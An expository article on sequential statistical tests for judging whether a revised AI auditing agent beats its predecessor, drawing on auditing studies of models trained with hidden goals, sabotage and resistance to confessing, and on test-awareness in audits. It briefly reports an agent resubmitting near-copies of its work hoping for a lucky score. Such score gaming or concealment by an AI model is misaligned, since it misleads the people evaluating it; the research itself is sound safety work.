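# Sequential Testing for Deciding Whether a New Version of an AI Auditing Agent Is Better

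## Auditing agents, their successive versions and the problem of peeking

An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another AI model, the target model, and reports hidden or harmful behaviour. Developers build these agents because a thorough audit by people takes a lot of expert time. Developers keep revising the agents, for example by changing the prompt, adding a tool or dividing the work differently, and after each revision someone has to decide whether the new version really finds more than the old one. They base this decision on test audits, which cost money and have results that depend partly on chance. Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for decisions where results arrive one after another and the tester wants to stop as soon as they are clear enough.

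During an audit, the agent, itself a language model, usually has a long exchange with the target, in which it sends messages, varies the target's instructions and calls whatever other tools it has. The investigator that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 target models with planted behaviours, keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. At the end it cuts the list to at most ten entries, and a second language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Because this check requires a known answer, researchers train an ordinary model to show some odd behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and then often train it not to confess. Auditing such a model is called an auditing game. One complete audit of one target by one version of the agent is a run, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) marks it as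 a success or a failure.

Some games also include clean models, because otherwise an agent that flagged every model would get a perfect score. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used three models trained to sabotage their developer and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly, but the agent's own reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

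In July 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an early attempt to measure such systems. Its investigator agent had tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability (reading a model's internal activity). In a game that human teams had played before, the agent had to find the goal that a model had learned to pursue and keep secret. It succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had an outer agent pool their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. A different agent, which writes behavioural tests on request, distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

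The 42% figure takes more runs to achieve than the 13% figure, because each pooled investigation uses many single runs. Anyone comparing two versions therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as one attempt.

Agents are easier to study than human auditors, who can play a given game only once because they then know the answer. A developer can restart an agent from the same blank state as often as they like and estimate its success rate from repeated runs. The results are noisy, so the developer needs statistics to interpret them. For example, an unchanged agent with a true success rate of 13% will have no successes in 20 runs about 6% of the time. It will have five or more, an observed rate of at least 25%, about 11% of the time.

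### The development loop

Development is a loop. Somebody changes the incumbent, which is the version now in use, to make a candidate, tries the candidate on a test pool of target models, and then keeps or discards the change. Each pass through the loop is called a generation, and the rule that turns test results into a decision is called the gate.

A change may touch the prompts, the tools or the scaffold, which is the software that feeds the language model information and carries out its actions. People have made most of the documented changes to auditing agents, including those to Petri, an open-source agent that Anthropic released in October 2025. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers read transcripts, looked for places where the target could tell that the scenario was a test, and rewrote the scenario instructions. They also added a classifier that sends implausible messages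 back for rewriting before the target sees them. On Claude models, the new instructions alone cut the rate at which targets remarked that they were being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. However, the temptations were now subtler, so some targets missed them, and the agent recorded less of one behaviour it was looking for.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) then gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The paper's measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the targets cheated. A third version of Petri followed, and Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* announced that the nonprofit Meridian Labs would take over its development. Every Claude model since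 Sonnet 4.5 has gone through Petri as part of its alignment assessment, so a revision that makes the agent worse can weaken the checks on a model's release.

AI systems have begun to propose changes themselves. In a small pilot, *AlphaPetri* had an AI evolve Petri's scenario instructions and keep the high scorers; 4 of its 15 scenarios drew out deception, compared with 5 of 15 written by people. Most of the evidence comes from related work, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and test them on safety benchmarks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) followed an AI that improves other agents and found that it usually starts by changing the prompt and long-term memory. When added advice stops helping, it moves on to software that enforces the advice, such as a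 tracker that warns when turns are running out.

Such a loop can produce real gains that are small at each step. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), ten iterations raised a coding agent's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, an average of 0.7 percentage points per iteration. A difference that small cannot be detected just by looking at the results of twenty runs, or even two hundred.

The loop also lets a tester check the running score after every run, after every target model or whenever a batch of parallel runs comes back, and stop and draw a conclusion at any of these points.

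### What a test can get wrong

Suppose that long use has shown the incumbent to succeed in 40% of runs, and a developer gives the candidate 20 runs. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that the candidate's true success rate is 40% or lower. Accepting the candidate when the null hypothesis is true is a false acceptance, which statisticians call a false positive or Type I error. The tester limits the probability of a false acceptance in advance, usually to 5%. The opposite mistake, a missed improvement, is rejecting a candidate that is better. Power is the probability of accepting a candidate that is better by a given amount, and by convention experimenters plan for 80%.

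Now suppose the candidate succeeds in 12 of 20 runs, a rate of 60%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the candidate were only as good as the incumbent, with a true rate of 40%. That probability is 0.057, so the candidate fails a 5% gate. This does not mean the candidate has a 5.7% chance of being no better than the incumbent, which would also depend on how common such candidates are. Thirteen successes would have passed, with a p-value of 0.021. A gate this strict has little power with so few runs. A candidate with a true rate of 60% would reach 13 successes in only 42% of tests, so the developer would miss a 20-point improvement more often than not.

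### Why looking early breaks the test

Twelve out of 20 is promising but inconclusive, so it is natural to run a few more trials. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, describes this habit among laboratory scientists, who guess a sample size, find the result not quite significant, then add experiments and retest until the p-value reaches 0.05 or they give up. This is disparagingly called peeking. The general term for deciding when to stop after seeing the data is optional stopping.

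In the example, five more runs bring the total to 25, and 15 successes out of 25 would pass a 5% test planned for that size. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent and has 12 successes after 20 runs has a 32% chance of getting the at least three more it needs. If a developer always allows this second look when the first one fails, the overall false acceptance rate is 4.0%, nearly double the 2.1% of the single test at 20 runs. The rate stays below 5% only because successes come in whole numbers, which makes each separate look stricter than it has to be, and a few more looks would use up that margin.

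Medical statisticians worked out the general pattern because doctors wanted to stop trials early. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the error rates in 1969, and Ludbrook reprints several of them. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) gives the figure for five looks, based on 10,000 simulated trials of two equally good treatments.

| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
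|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Later work supports these figures. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson brought the ten-look result, "nearly 20%", to practising doctors in a two-page note. A simulation with 100 looks in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave 37.6%.

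The table gives error rates for two-sided tests, which count false verdicts in either direction, on continuous measurements. A gate that accepts only improvements, with the same cut-off, starts from 2.5% and makes about half as many errors, but its error rate grows in much the same proportion with repeated looks. Audit results are successes and failures rather than continuous measurements, and their error rates climb more slowly. In Ludbrook's figures for matched pairs, with a look after every pair, the error rate is 5.5% at 10 pairs, 10.7% at 20 and 22.7% at 100.

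Repeated looks raise the false positive rate because the test score keeps fluctuating as runs accumulate. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gap between its successes and the expected number drifts up and down like a random walk. A significance test divides that gap by its standard deviation at the current sample size, so the resulting score varies as widely after 5,000 runs as after 50. At any single look fixed in advance, the score has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, but each further look adds another chance. Ten looks give a false positive rate of 19%, rather than the 40% that ten independent tests would give, because successive looks share most of their data.

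With no cap on the number of runs, the false positive rate goes to 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes for online experiments, where companies compare two versions of a web page. The paper also tested a rule of stopping only if the p-value is below 0.05 and the sample is big enough according to a sample-size calculator that uses the effect seen so far. By 10,000 observations, this rule's error rate was also more than double the intended rate. The calculator doesn't prevent false positives because the lucky streak that lowers the p-value also inflates the effect used in the calculation.

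Peeking at the score raises the false acceptance rate when the developer is free to accept the new version whenever the score looks favourable. A developer who waits for the planned number of runs before deciding can check the score at any time and keep the 5% guarantee. Stopping early only to abandon a hopeless candidate cannot raise the false acceptance rate either, though it loses some power.

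Early stopping also makes gains look larger than they are, even with stricter limits. In a simulation in the course text *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the tester checked the results up to ten times, with limits tightened to keep false positives at 5%. The true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the trials that reached significance gave an average estimate of 0.53. A developer who adds up the gains reported at each acceptance will overestimate the agent's total improvement, even if every accepted version was better than the last.

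### Many candidates and a reused test pool

A gate whose error rate holds under repeated looks still covers only one comparison. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that the stated error rate of such a test holds for one fixed candidate on fresh test items. Picking the best of several candidates before the test breaks the guarantee, and so does reusing the same items across generations. Repeated looks, multiple candidates and a reused test pool are separate problems, and a gate can solve one without reducing the others.

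If a developer never peeks but tries 20 useless candidates, each with its own properly planned 5% test, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent. Tests that compare candidates with the same incumbent score, which may be lucky or unlucky, are correlated. This changes the 64%, but the expected number of false acceptances is still one (20 × 0.05).

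How much this matters depends on how many proposals are good. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks and scored every rewrite on 600 separate items. After the first rewrite, which often helped, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the incumbent. Suppose a gate accepts 80% of good proposals and 5% of useless ones. If 39% of proposals are good, about 9% of the accepted ones are useless. If only 4% are good, about 60% of the accepted ones are useless.

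Most loops have no such gate and keep a change if the score went up. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tested that rule on small language models revising their own prompts, in a setting where no real gain was possible. The rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check found that 72 to 100% of them had brought no improvement. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones, so false acceptances may not usually make a system worse, but they do add false improvements to its history.

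An AI proposer can make the number of tests very large. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents produced a couple of hundred scored submissions in about 16 hours. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of the same work in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance. Statistically, these were repeated tests of one candidate, even though a log would list them as separate candidates.

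Reusing the test pool causes harm even when each generation has only one candidate and nobody looks at the results early. Each accepted change did well on the same target models, so the agent gradually becomes fitted to those models, including their peculiarities. Anthropic acknowledged a form of this problem in its 2025 work, which used the hidden-goal game both to develop and to test the investigator. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a perfect safety score that turned out to be an artefact of the tasks used for selection. Extra runs on the old pool do not help, because they only measure more precisely how well the agent does on targets it has already been fitted to.

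## Stating what counts as an improvement

A developer can test whether a candidate is "better" only after stating what should be higher, for which target models, and by how much. The estimand is the quantity a study aims to estimate. For an auditing agent, it is usually a success rate, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if the agent repeatedly audited a given population of target models under given conditions.

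### Which success rate

The choice of population can change the decision. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each AuditBench target with each of several tool sets. It named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write batches of text openings for the target to continue.

This gain of 22.5 points is an average over four kinds of target. The agent with the tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on the half of the targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but in only about 31% on the half that had learned from example conversations. On the hardest quarter of the targets, which had learned from conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool beat the plain agent by more than 2.1 points. A developer who mostly expects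 to audit models like these has little reason to adopt the tool.

The developer has to decide how much weight each kind of target gets. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compares coding agents under two weightings, one that counts every task equally and one that counts every code repository equally. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents, only five had a stable winner, and 39 were too close or too uncertain to call with a 2-point threshold. Huang also points out that such a score belongs to a whole configuration of model, prompts, tools and budget. If a candidate has both a new prompt and a new underlying model, the test cannot show which change helped.

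A claim about the targets in the pool is also weaker than a claim about targets of that kind. The first is subject only to chance variation between runs, while the second also depends on which targets were sampled, since a different sample might have favoured the other version. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, scores each system on a locked set of tasks but calculates uncertainty as if the tasks were one draw from the process that generated them. It makes no claim about business tasks in general. Similarly, neither claim about an auditing agent extends to models that picked up a bad behaviour by accident in ordinary training.

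### The margin and the null hypothesis

Let p0 be the incumbent's success rate and p1 the candidate's. The developer can make at least three claims about them, each with its own null hypothesis.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to rule out | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain | p1 − p0 is zero or negative | The change costs nothing to adopt |
| A gain of at least 5 points | p1 − p0 is below 5 points | The change adds cost or complexity |
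| No loss beyond 2 points | p1 − p0 is below −2 points | The change has some other benefit, such as cheaper audits |

The 5 and the 2 are margins. The FDA guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) allows for the second kind of claim by building the smallest worthwhile effect into the null hypothesis. The third kind is called a non-inferiority claim.

One way to test all three is to calculate a lower bound for the true gain, using a method that sets the bound too high in at most 5% of tests. Suppose a candidate scores 4 points above the incumbent and the lower bound is 1 point. The result supports "any gain" and "no loss beyond 2 points", but not "at least 5 points". If the observed difference is zero and the bound is −1.5 points, the result supports only "no loss beyond 2 points" (non-inferiority). If the candidate scores 6 points higher but the bound is −3 points, the result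 supports none of the three, because the test was too small.

Some gates apply the margin to the observed score instead. *ParEvalLayer* (2026), a method for choosing between agents from partial results, promotes an agent when its observed advantage on the full set of tasks exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0, 5 or 10 points. This rule is clear, but it doesn't limit the chance that the true gain is smaller than the threshold.

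A test that requires a minimum true gain is hard to pass. A candidate whose true gain is exactly 5 points will pass a test for "at least 5 points" at the 5% significance level only about 5% of the time, so a developer who hopes for a 5-point gain should set the margin lower. In a loop like the one in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, where the average gain was 0.7 points per iteration, a 5-point margin would reject nearly every useful change.

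Non-inferiority is easy to confuse with a failure to find harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an updated model is 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 10 points. A gate that releases the update unless the data show a significant loss beyond the tolerance would release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority gate, which releases the update only if the data rule out such a loss, would release it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first gate, a developer can make a harmful update more likely to pass by testing it less.

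Tolerated losses also add up. If ten generations each lose 2 points, the agent ends up 20 points worse, even though the claim held for each generation. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference version or limiting the cumulative loss.

### Pairing the runs

In a paired test, both versions audit the same target, each from a fresh start and under the same budget. Given the target, the outcome of one run has no influence on the other, so their probabilities multiply:

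- The candidate wins, meaning that it succeeds and the incumbent fails, with probability p1(1 − p0).
- The candidate loses with probability p0(1 − p1).
- Both succeed with probability p1p0, and both fail with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p0).

With the AuditBench rates of 35.5% and 58%, the candidate wins 0.58 × 0.645 = 37.4% of pairs and loses 0.355 × 0.42 = 14.9%. About 52% of pairs are therefore discordant, and the candidate wins about 71.5% of those.

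The probability of a win minus the probability of a loss is p1 − p0, because the p1p0 terms cancel. If the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely whatever the success rate, so testing for any gain amounts to testing whether a coin is fair. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired successes and failures, does this and ignores pairs in which both versions had the same result.

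With a margin, the new version's win rate among discordant pairs is no longer 1/2 at the boundary. If a share d of pairs is discordant, a gain of m in the success rate corresponds to a win rate of 1/2 + m/(2d) among them. When d is 52%, a 5-point gain means winning 54.8% of discordant pairs, and a 2-point loss means winning 48.1%. The tester does not know d in advance, so they have to estimate it or test the difference in success rates directly.

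The figure of 52% was calculated as if all targets were equally hard, but their difficulty varies widely. The plain AuditBench agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs and another, deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. Suppose that half the targets are easy, with success rates of 60% for the incumbent and 86% for the candidate, and half are hard, with rates of 11% and 30%. The averages are still 35.5% and 58%, but only 39% of pairs are discordant, and the candidate wins 79% of them.

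Pairing helps because it removes these differences in difficulty from the comparison. In this example, it lowers the variance of the estimated gain by 29% compared with testing the two versions on separate random targets. If all targets were equally hard, pairing would not lower the variance. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a larger benefit on a public ranking of language models, where the usual unpaired formula called for a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. The benefit is probably smaller for audits, because language models tend to get the same questions right, while audits of one target vary more from run to run.

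"The same budget" needs a definition too. Sheshadri and colleagues stopped each investigation after the agent had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), not counting the output of its tools. The text-completion tool can collect 100 responses from the target in a single call, with a second model writing the prompts. The comparison between 35.5% and 58% therefore holds the agent's own writing constant, but not the total computation.

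### Several requirements at once

A higher success rate is not enough to count as an improvement in an agent that people rely on for safety. AuditBench has no clean targets and doesn't penalize wrong guesses as long as one of the ten is right. An agent that had learned the list of 14 possible behaviours could name ten of them without looking at the target and succeed 71% of the time, well above the best real result.

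Testing the agent on clean models exposes this kind of guessing, but the result depends on which clean models the developer picks. The two clean models that Treutlein and colleagues used behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and the human auditor found warning signs in both. If the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been the clean model, the agent would have picked out all three saboteurs unaided instead of only one.

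An average can also hide a loss on one class of behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of Petri's conversations with the target, the investigator found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60, partly because it relied on the summaries and explored less.

A reasonable gate might therefore have three requirements:

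| Requirement | Tested on | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more hidden behaviours | All targets with a planted behaviour | The success rate does not rise |
| Raises no more false alarms | Clean models | The false-alarm rate rises by more than 2 points |
| Loses nothing important | Each important class of behaviour | The success rate in that class falls by more than 2 points |

A candidate that passes the other two requirements must still pass the first, because small tolerated losses in every class could add up to a lower average.

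When a candidate must pass every test to be accepted, the individual tests don't need to be stricter because there are several of them. They would if passing any one were enough, since every extra test would add a chance of a false success. But when all must be passed, a candidate that should be rejected fails to meet at least one requirement, and it can be accepted only by passing the test of that requirement. This happens with probability at most α, the error level of each test. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore at most α, however many requirements there are and whether or not their results are correlated. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The argument covers one candidate, fixed before the test, so it doesn't remove the problem of trying many candidates.

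Zhang and colleagues simulated such a gate for model updates, with a separate tolerance for each slice, their term for a class of tasks or users. In one scenario, a single slice was slightly worse than its tolerance allowed. With 512 examples per slice and 32 slices, the joint gate released the harmful update in 2.6% of trials, against a target of 5%. A gate that tested each slice for significant harm, and corrected for the number of slices, released it in 99.7%. The correction made harm harder to detect, which made releasing a harmful update more likely.

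The joint gate loses power instead. If a good candidate would pass each of three independent requirements 80% of the time, it would pass all three only 51% of the time. In the simulation, a safe update truly improved every slice by 1 point, and the tolerance was 2 points.

| Examples per slice | Safe update passes, 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
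| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the slices shared all their random variation, the pass rate for 32 slices and 512 examples rose from 24% to 96%. Real classes of behaviour probably fall in between.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with about 36 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. It rejected all ten proposed updates, even though one set of five had a higher average accuracy than the networks they would replace. This test used a particularly cautious bound, but AuditBench would have a similar problem if its 14 behaviours were treated as separate classes. With 64 runs per behaviour, the standard error of the difference between two versions can reach 9 points. A developer with that much data should protect a few broad classes or accept much wider tolerances.

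### What a success rate leaves out

AuditBench gives the same credit for noticing that a model flatters its users as for noticing that it plants flaws in other systems' training. Averaging can also hide severe findings. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but averages over thousands of conversations did not reveal it. A developer can weight findings by severity, provided that it sets the weights before the test. Each pair then gives a difference on a scale instead of a win, a loss or a tie, so the simple coin test no longer applies.

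New discoveries are harder to score, because the grader looks for a known answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched about 11,000 of their audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour, they found that some targets continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. They traced this to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An investigator that had reported the fault would have received no credit for it. Someone has to read a sample of the findings marked wrong to know whether a candidate has become better at noticing behaviour nobody planted.

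A claim of improvement can include lower cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an efficiency gain as a non-inferior result that uses less of at least one resource, where the 95% interval for the difference in resource use lies entirely below zero. An agent that finds as much at half the price meets this definition, and the developer can spend the saving on more audits.

### What to fix before the first run

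*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* sets out a simple gate of this kind.

 This 2026 paper has the developer fix the two versions, the measure, the number of pairs m, the desired gain τ and the error level δ in advance. The developer also sets an allowance b for how far the test might overstate the gain in real use. The candidate passes only if its average advantage over m fresh pairs exceeds

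τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

The last term covers chance and shrinks as m grows. The allowance b does not shrink, and the test data cannot supply it. If the measure is biased in the candidate's favour, more runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. The rule also permits just one look, after all m pairs. A developer who wants to check a growing set of results needs a sequential test, but most of the same choices still have to come first:

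- the exact incumbent and candidate, including the underlying models, prompts and tools
- the target models, the clean models, and the weight of each class
- what counts as one run, and its budget
- the grader and its instructions, although *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines whether even a fixed grader can err differently on different versions
- the margin and error level for each requirement
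- the stopping rule, the maximum number of pairs, and the decision if the test reaches that maximum without a result, which would normally be to keep the incumbent

The incumbent also needs fresh runs, because its old score may not reflect present conditions. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% for their plain agent. When the experiments were repeated, the rate was 35.5%. A candidate compared with the old score would have started about 1.5 points behind, which is most of a 2-point margin.

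If the developer repairs a failed candidate and wants to retest it, Zhang and colleagues treat the repaired version as a new attempt, which needs new data or a sequential design chosen before the first test began.

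## The sequential probability ratio test and tests with planned looks

Before a sequential test begins, the developer sets how strong the evidence must be to stop at each point where stopping is allowed. Wald (1945) presented the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which allows a decision after every result, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Group-sequential designs, which medical researchers use widely, allow a decision only at a few planned looks at the data.

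### Wald's test for discordant pairs

The SPRT compares two exact predictions. For paired audits, both are values for the candidate's share of wins among discordant pairs. The first, q0, is 50%, the share for equally good versions. The second, q1, is the share that the developer expects of a worthwhile candidate, which is 71.5% in the AuditBench example. Statisticians call such predictions simple hypotheses because each one fixes the probability of every possible result.

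A win is 0.715/0.5 = 1.43 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a loss is 0.285/0.5 = 0.57 times as probable. Multiplying these factors over all the pairs so far gives the likelihood ratio. It is easier to add their logarithms, so after W wins and L losses the tester has

log likelihood ratio = W ln(q1/q0) + L ln((1 − q1)/(1 − q0)).

Here each win adds 0.358 and each loss subtracts 0.562. Tied pairs leave the total unchanged, although each still costs two audits.

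Let α be the allowed chance of a false acceptance and β the allowed chance of missing an improvement of the planned size. The tester accepts the candidate when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), rejects it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise runs another pair. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are +2.77 and −1.56.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, derives the upper limit in a short proof. Suppose the tester accepts once the likelihood ratio reaches some number B. Every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is then at least B times as probable under q1 as under q0. The total probability of acceptance under q1, 1 − β, is therefore at least B times the total under q0, α. So α is at most (1 − β)/B, and choosing B = (1 − β)/α gives Wald's limit. Because the proof covers sequences of every length, the bound holds even with a look after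 every pair. The lower limit follows in the same way.

Suppose the discordant pairs come in as follows.

| Discordant pairs | Results | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 wins | 0.72 |
| 3 | loss | 0.15 |
| 4–6 | 3 wins | 1.23 |
| 7 | loss | 0.66 |
| 8–11 | 4 wins | 2.09 |
| 12 | loss | 1.53 |
| 13–16 | 4 wins | 2.96 |

The total passes 2.77 at the 16th pair, and the tester accepts the candidate. Someone who ran an ordinary 5% test after every pair would have stopped at the 11th, with 9 wins and a p-value of 0.033. With the SPRT, the tester would have rejected the candidate after three straight losses at the start, or accepted it after eight straight wins.

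### How many pairs the test takes

The average length of a test is roughly the average total at the end divided by the average change per pair. If the true share is q1, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the expected number of pairs as approximately

[(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / [q1 ln(q1/q0) + (1 − q1) ln((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))].

In the example, this is 1.91/0.0955, or about 20 discordant pairs. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 31. If the versions are equally good, the SPRT takes about 13 pairs on average.

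These figures assume that the total stops exactly on a limit, but the last win or loss usually takes it slightly past. Counting all the possible sequences gives actual error rates of about 4.4% and 15%, both lower than planned, and an average of about 23 discordant pairs for a good candidate. A fixed test with those lower error rates would need about 38, so the saving is still close to 40%. Since about 52% of pairs are discordant in this example, getting 23 discordant pairs takes about 45 matched pairs, or 90 audits.

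Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test of the same two hypotheses whose error rates are both no higher than those of an SPRT needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Such a test therefore cannot use fewer observations on average than the SPRT under one hypothesis, even if it uses more under the other.

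The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the tester can stop after each one. Audits that run in parallel batches lose some of the saving, because the tester can stop only after a whole batch finishes. The theorem also covers only the average number of observations, and a single SPRT can run for a long time, so a developer should still set a maximum.

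### When the real gain is smaller than planned

The optimality theorem applies only if the true win share is exactly q0 or q1. Suppose the candidate really wins 55% of discordant pairs, which here corresponds to a gain of about 5 points in the success rate. The average change per pair is then

0.55 × 0.358 − 0.45 × 0.562 = −0.056.

The total drifts downward even though the candidate is better. The SPRT rejects such a candidate about 86% of the time, after about 20 discordant pairs on average. The total drifts downward for every true share below 61%, because such results are more typical of a 50% candidate than of a 71.5% one. A rejection therefore shows only that the evidence favoured "no gain" over "a gain of 22.5 points", not that the candidate is no better than the incumbent.

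The developer could set q1 to 55% instead. A win would then add only 0.095 and a loss would subtract 0.105. A candidate with a true share of 55% would therefore need about 380 discordant pairs on average, compared with about 620 in a fixed test. However, the smaller q1 requires more pairs than necessary when the gain is large. A candidate with a true share of 71.5% would need about 73 pairs to pass this test, rather than 23 with the larger q1.

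Chess programmers have met the same problem. A tester played the engine Komodo against a copy of itself that searched less deeply, using SPRT settings meant for tiny differences. The test stopped only after 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, when the lead was more than seven times the margin needed for 95% confidence. Linscott replied in *sprt and margin of error* that someone expecting a large improvement would probably choose other settings.

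A developer rarely knows the size of the gain, so in practice the hypotheses are composite, meaning that each covers a range of values, such as "the win share is 50% or less" and "the win share is above 50%". An SPRT between two chosen points still limits errors outside the gap between them, because a candidate below 50% is less likely to pass than one at 50%, and a candidate above 71.5% is more likely to pass than one at 71.5%. Between the two points, the test does not guarantee any particular power. Its average length there can exceed that of a fixed test, but only with error rates much stricter than 5% and 20%.

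The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes one remedy, Lorden's 2-SPRT, which picks a third value between the two points and runs two one-sided tests at once. In the audit example, the third value might be 61%. One test compares 61% with 50% and leads to accepting the candidate if it finishes first, while the other compares 61% with 71.5% and leads to rejection if it finishes first. With a suitable third value and small error rates, the 2-SPRT nearly minimises the largest average test length across all possible win shares. It shortens the test when the true win share lies between the two original points, but a candidate with a true share of 55% would still usually fail.

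### Mixtures and fitted values

A mixture SPRT tests several possible gains at once by averaging their likelihood ratios. If the null hypothesis is true, each ratio has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% gate the limit is 20. (The average is also the factor by which a gambler betting against the null hypothesis would have multiplied a stake.)

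In the sequence above, the likelihood ratio after 16 pairs was 19.4 for a share of 71.5% and 2.5 for a share of 55%. Their equally weighted average is 10.9, so the mixture test would continue. The delay is moderate when the gain is large, because the average must reach 20 once either ratio reaches 40, and doubling the ratio from 20 to 40 takes about seven more discordant pairs if the true share is 71.5%. If the true share is 55%, the ratio for 55% keeps growing and the candidate passes within about 750 pairs on average, whereas the ordinary SPRT would usually have rejected it after 20.

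This test has no lower stopping limit, so it could go on forever with a useless candidate. The developer still needs a maximum sample size or a rule for giving up.

A mixture can also cover a continuous range of gains. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* gives the version for comparing two averages, in which the weights follow a bell curve with spread τ:

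√(V/(V + nτ²)) × exp(n²τ²D² / (2V(V + nτ²))).

Here n is the number of results for each version, D is the observed difference minus the difference under the null hypothesis, and V is the sum of the variances of a single result from each version. The test in *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) rejects the null hypothesis when the formula's value reaches 1/α. A poor choice of τ slows the test but does not invalidate it. The formula treats the averages as normally distributed, which is doubtful for twenty results that are each a success or a failure. A large loss also raises the value as much as an equally large gain, so a gate must check the sign of D as well.

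A generalised SPRT instead fills in unknown quantities with the values that best fit the data under each hypothesis. This is useful for a claim with a margin, such as a gain of 5 points rather than none, because neither hypothesis fixes the share of discordant pairs and the tester can estimate it from the results. However, the guarantee is weaker than a mixture's. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the generalised test behaves like an SPRT as the error probabilities approach zero. A test on a small set of audits may be far from that limit.

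### How chess programmers accept changes

Fishtest tests changes to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, on many contributors' computers. A version with the proposed change plays against the current version until a generalised SPRT reaches a limit. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, virtually all top engines use the SPRT. Testing chess engines resembles testing auditing agents because both involve a stream of small changes, noisy results and a decision after each test.

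Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. On the ordinary Elo scale, an advantage of 2 points means an expected score of 50.3% instead of 50%. Fishtest uses a normalised version of the scale, so that the expected length of a test depends on the chosen values and not on how many games are drawn. These are its current settings:

| Test | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, short games (10 seconds plus 0.1 per move) | 0 | 2 |
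| Gain, long games (60 seconds plus 0.6 per move) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Non-regression, short or long games | −1.75 | 0.25 |

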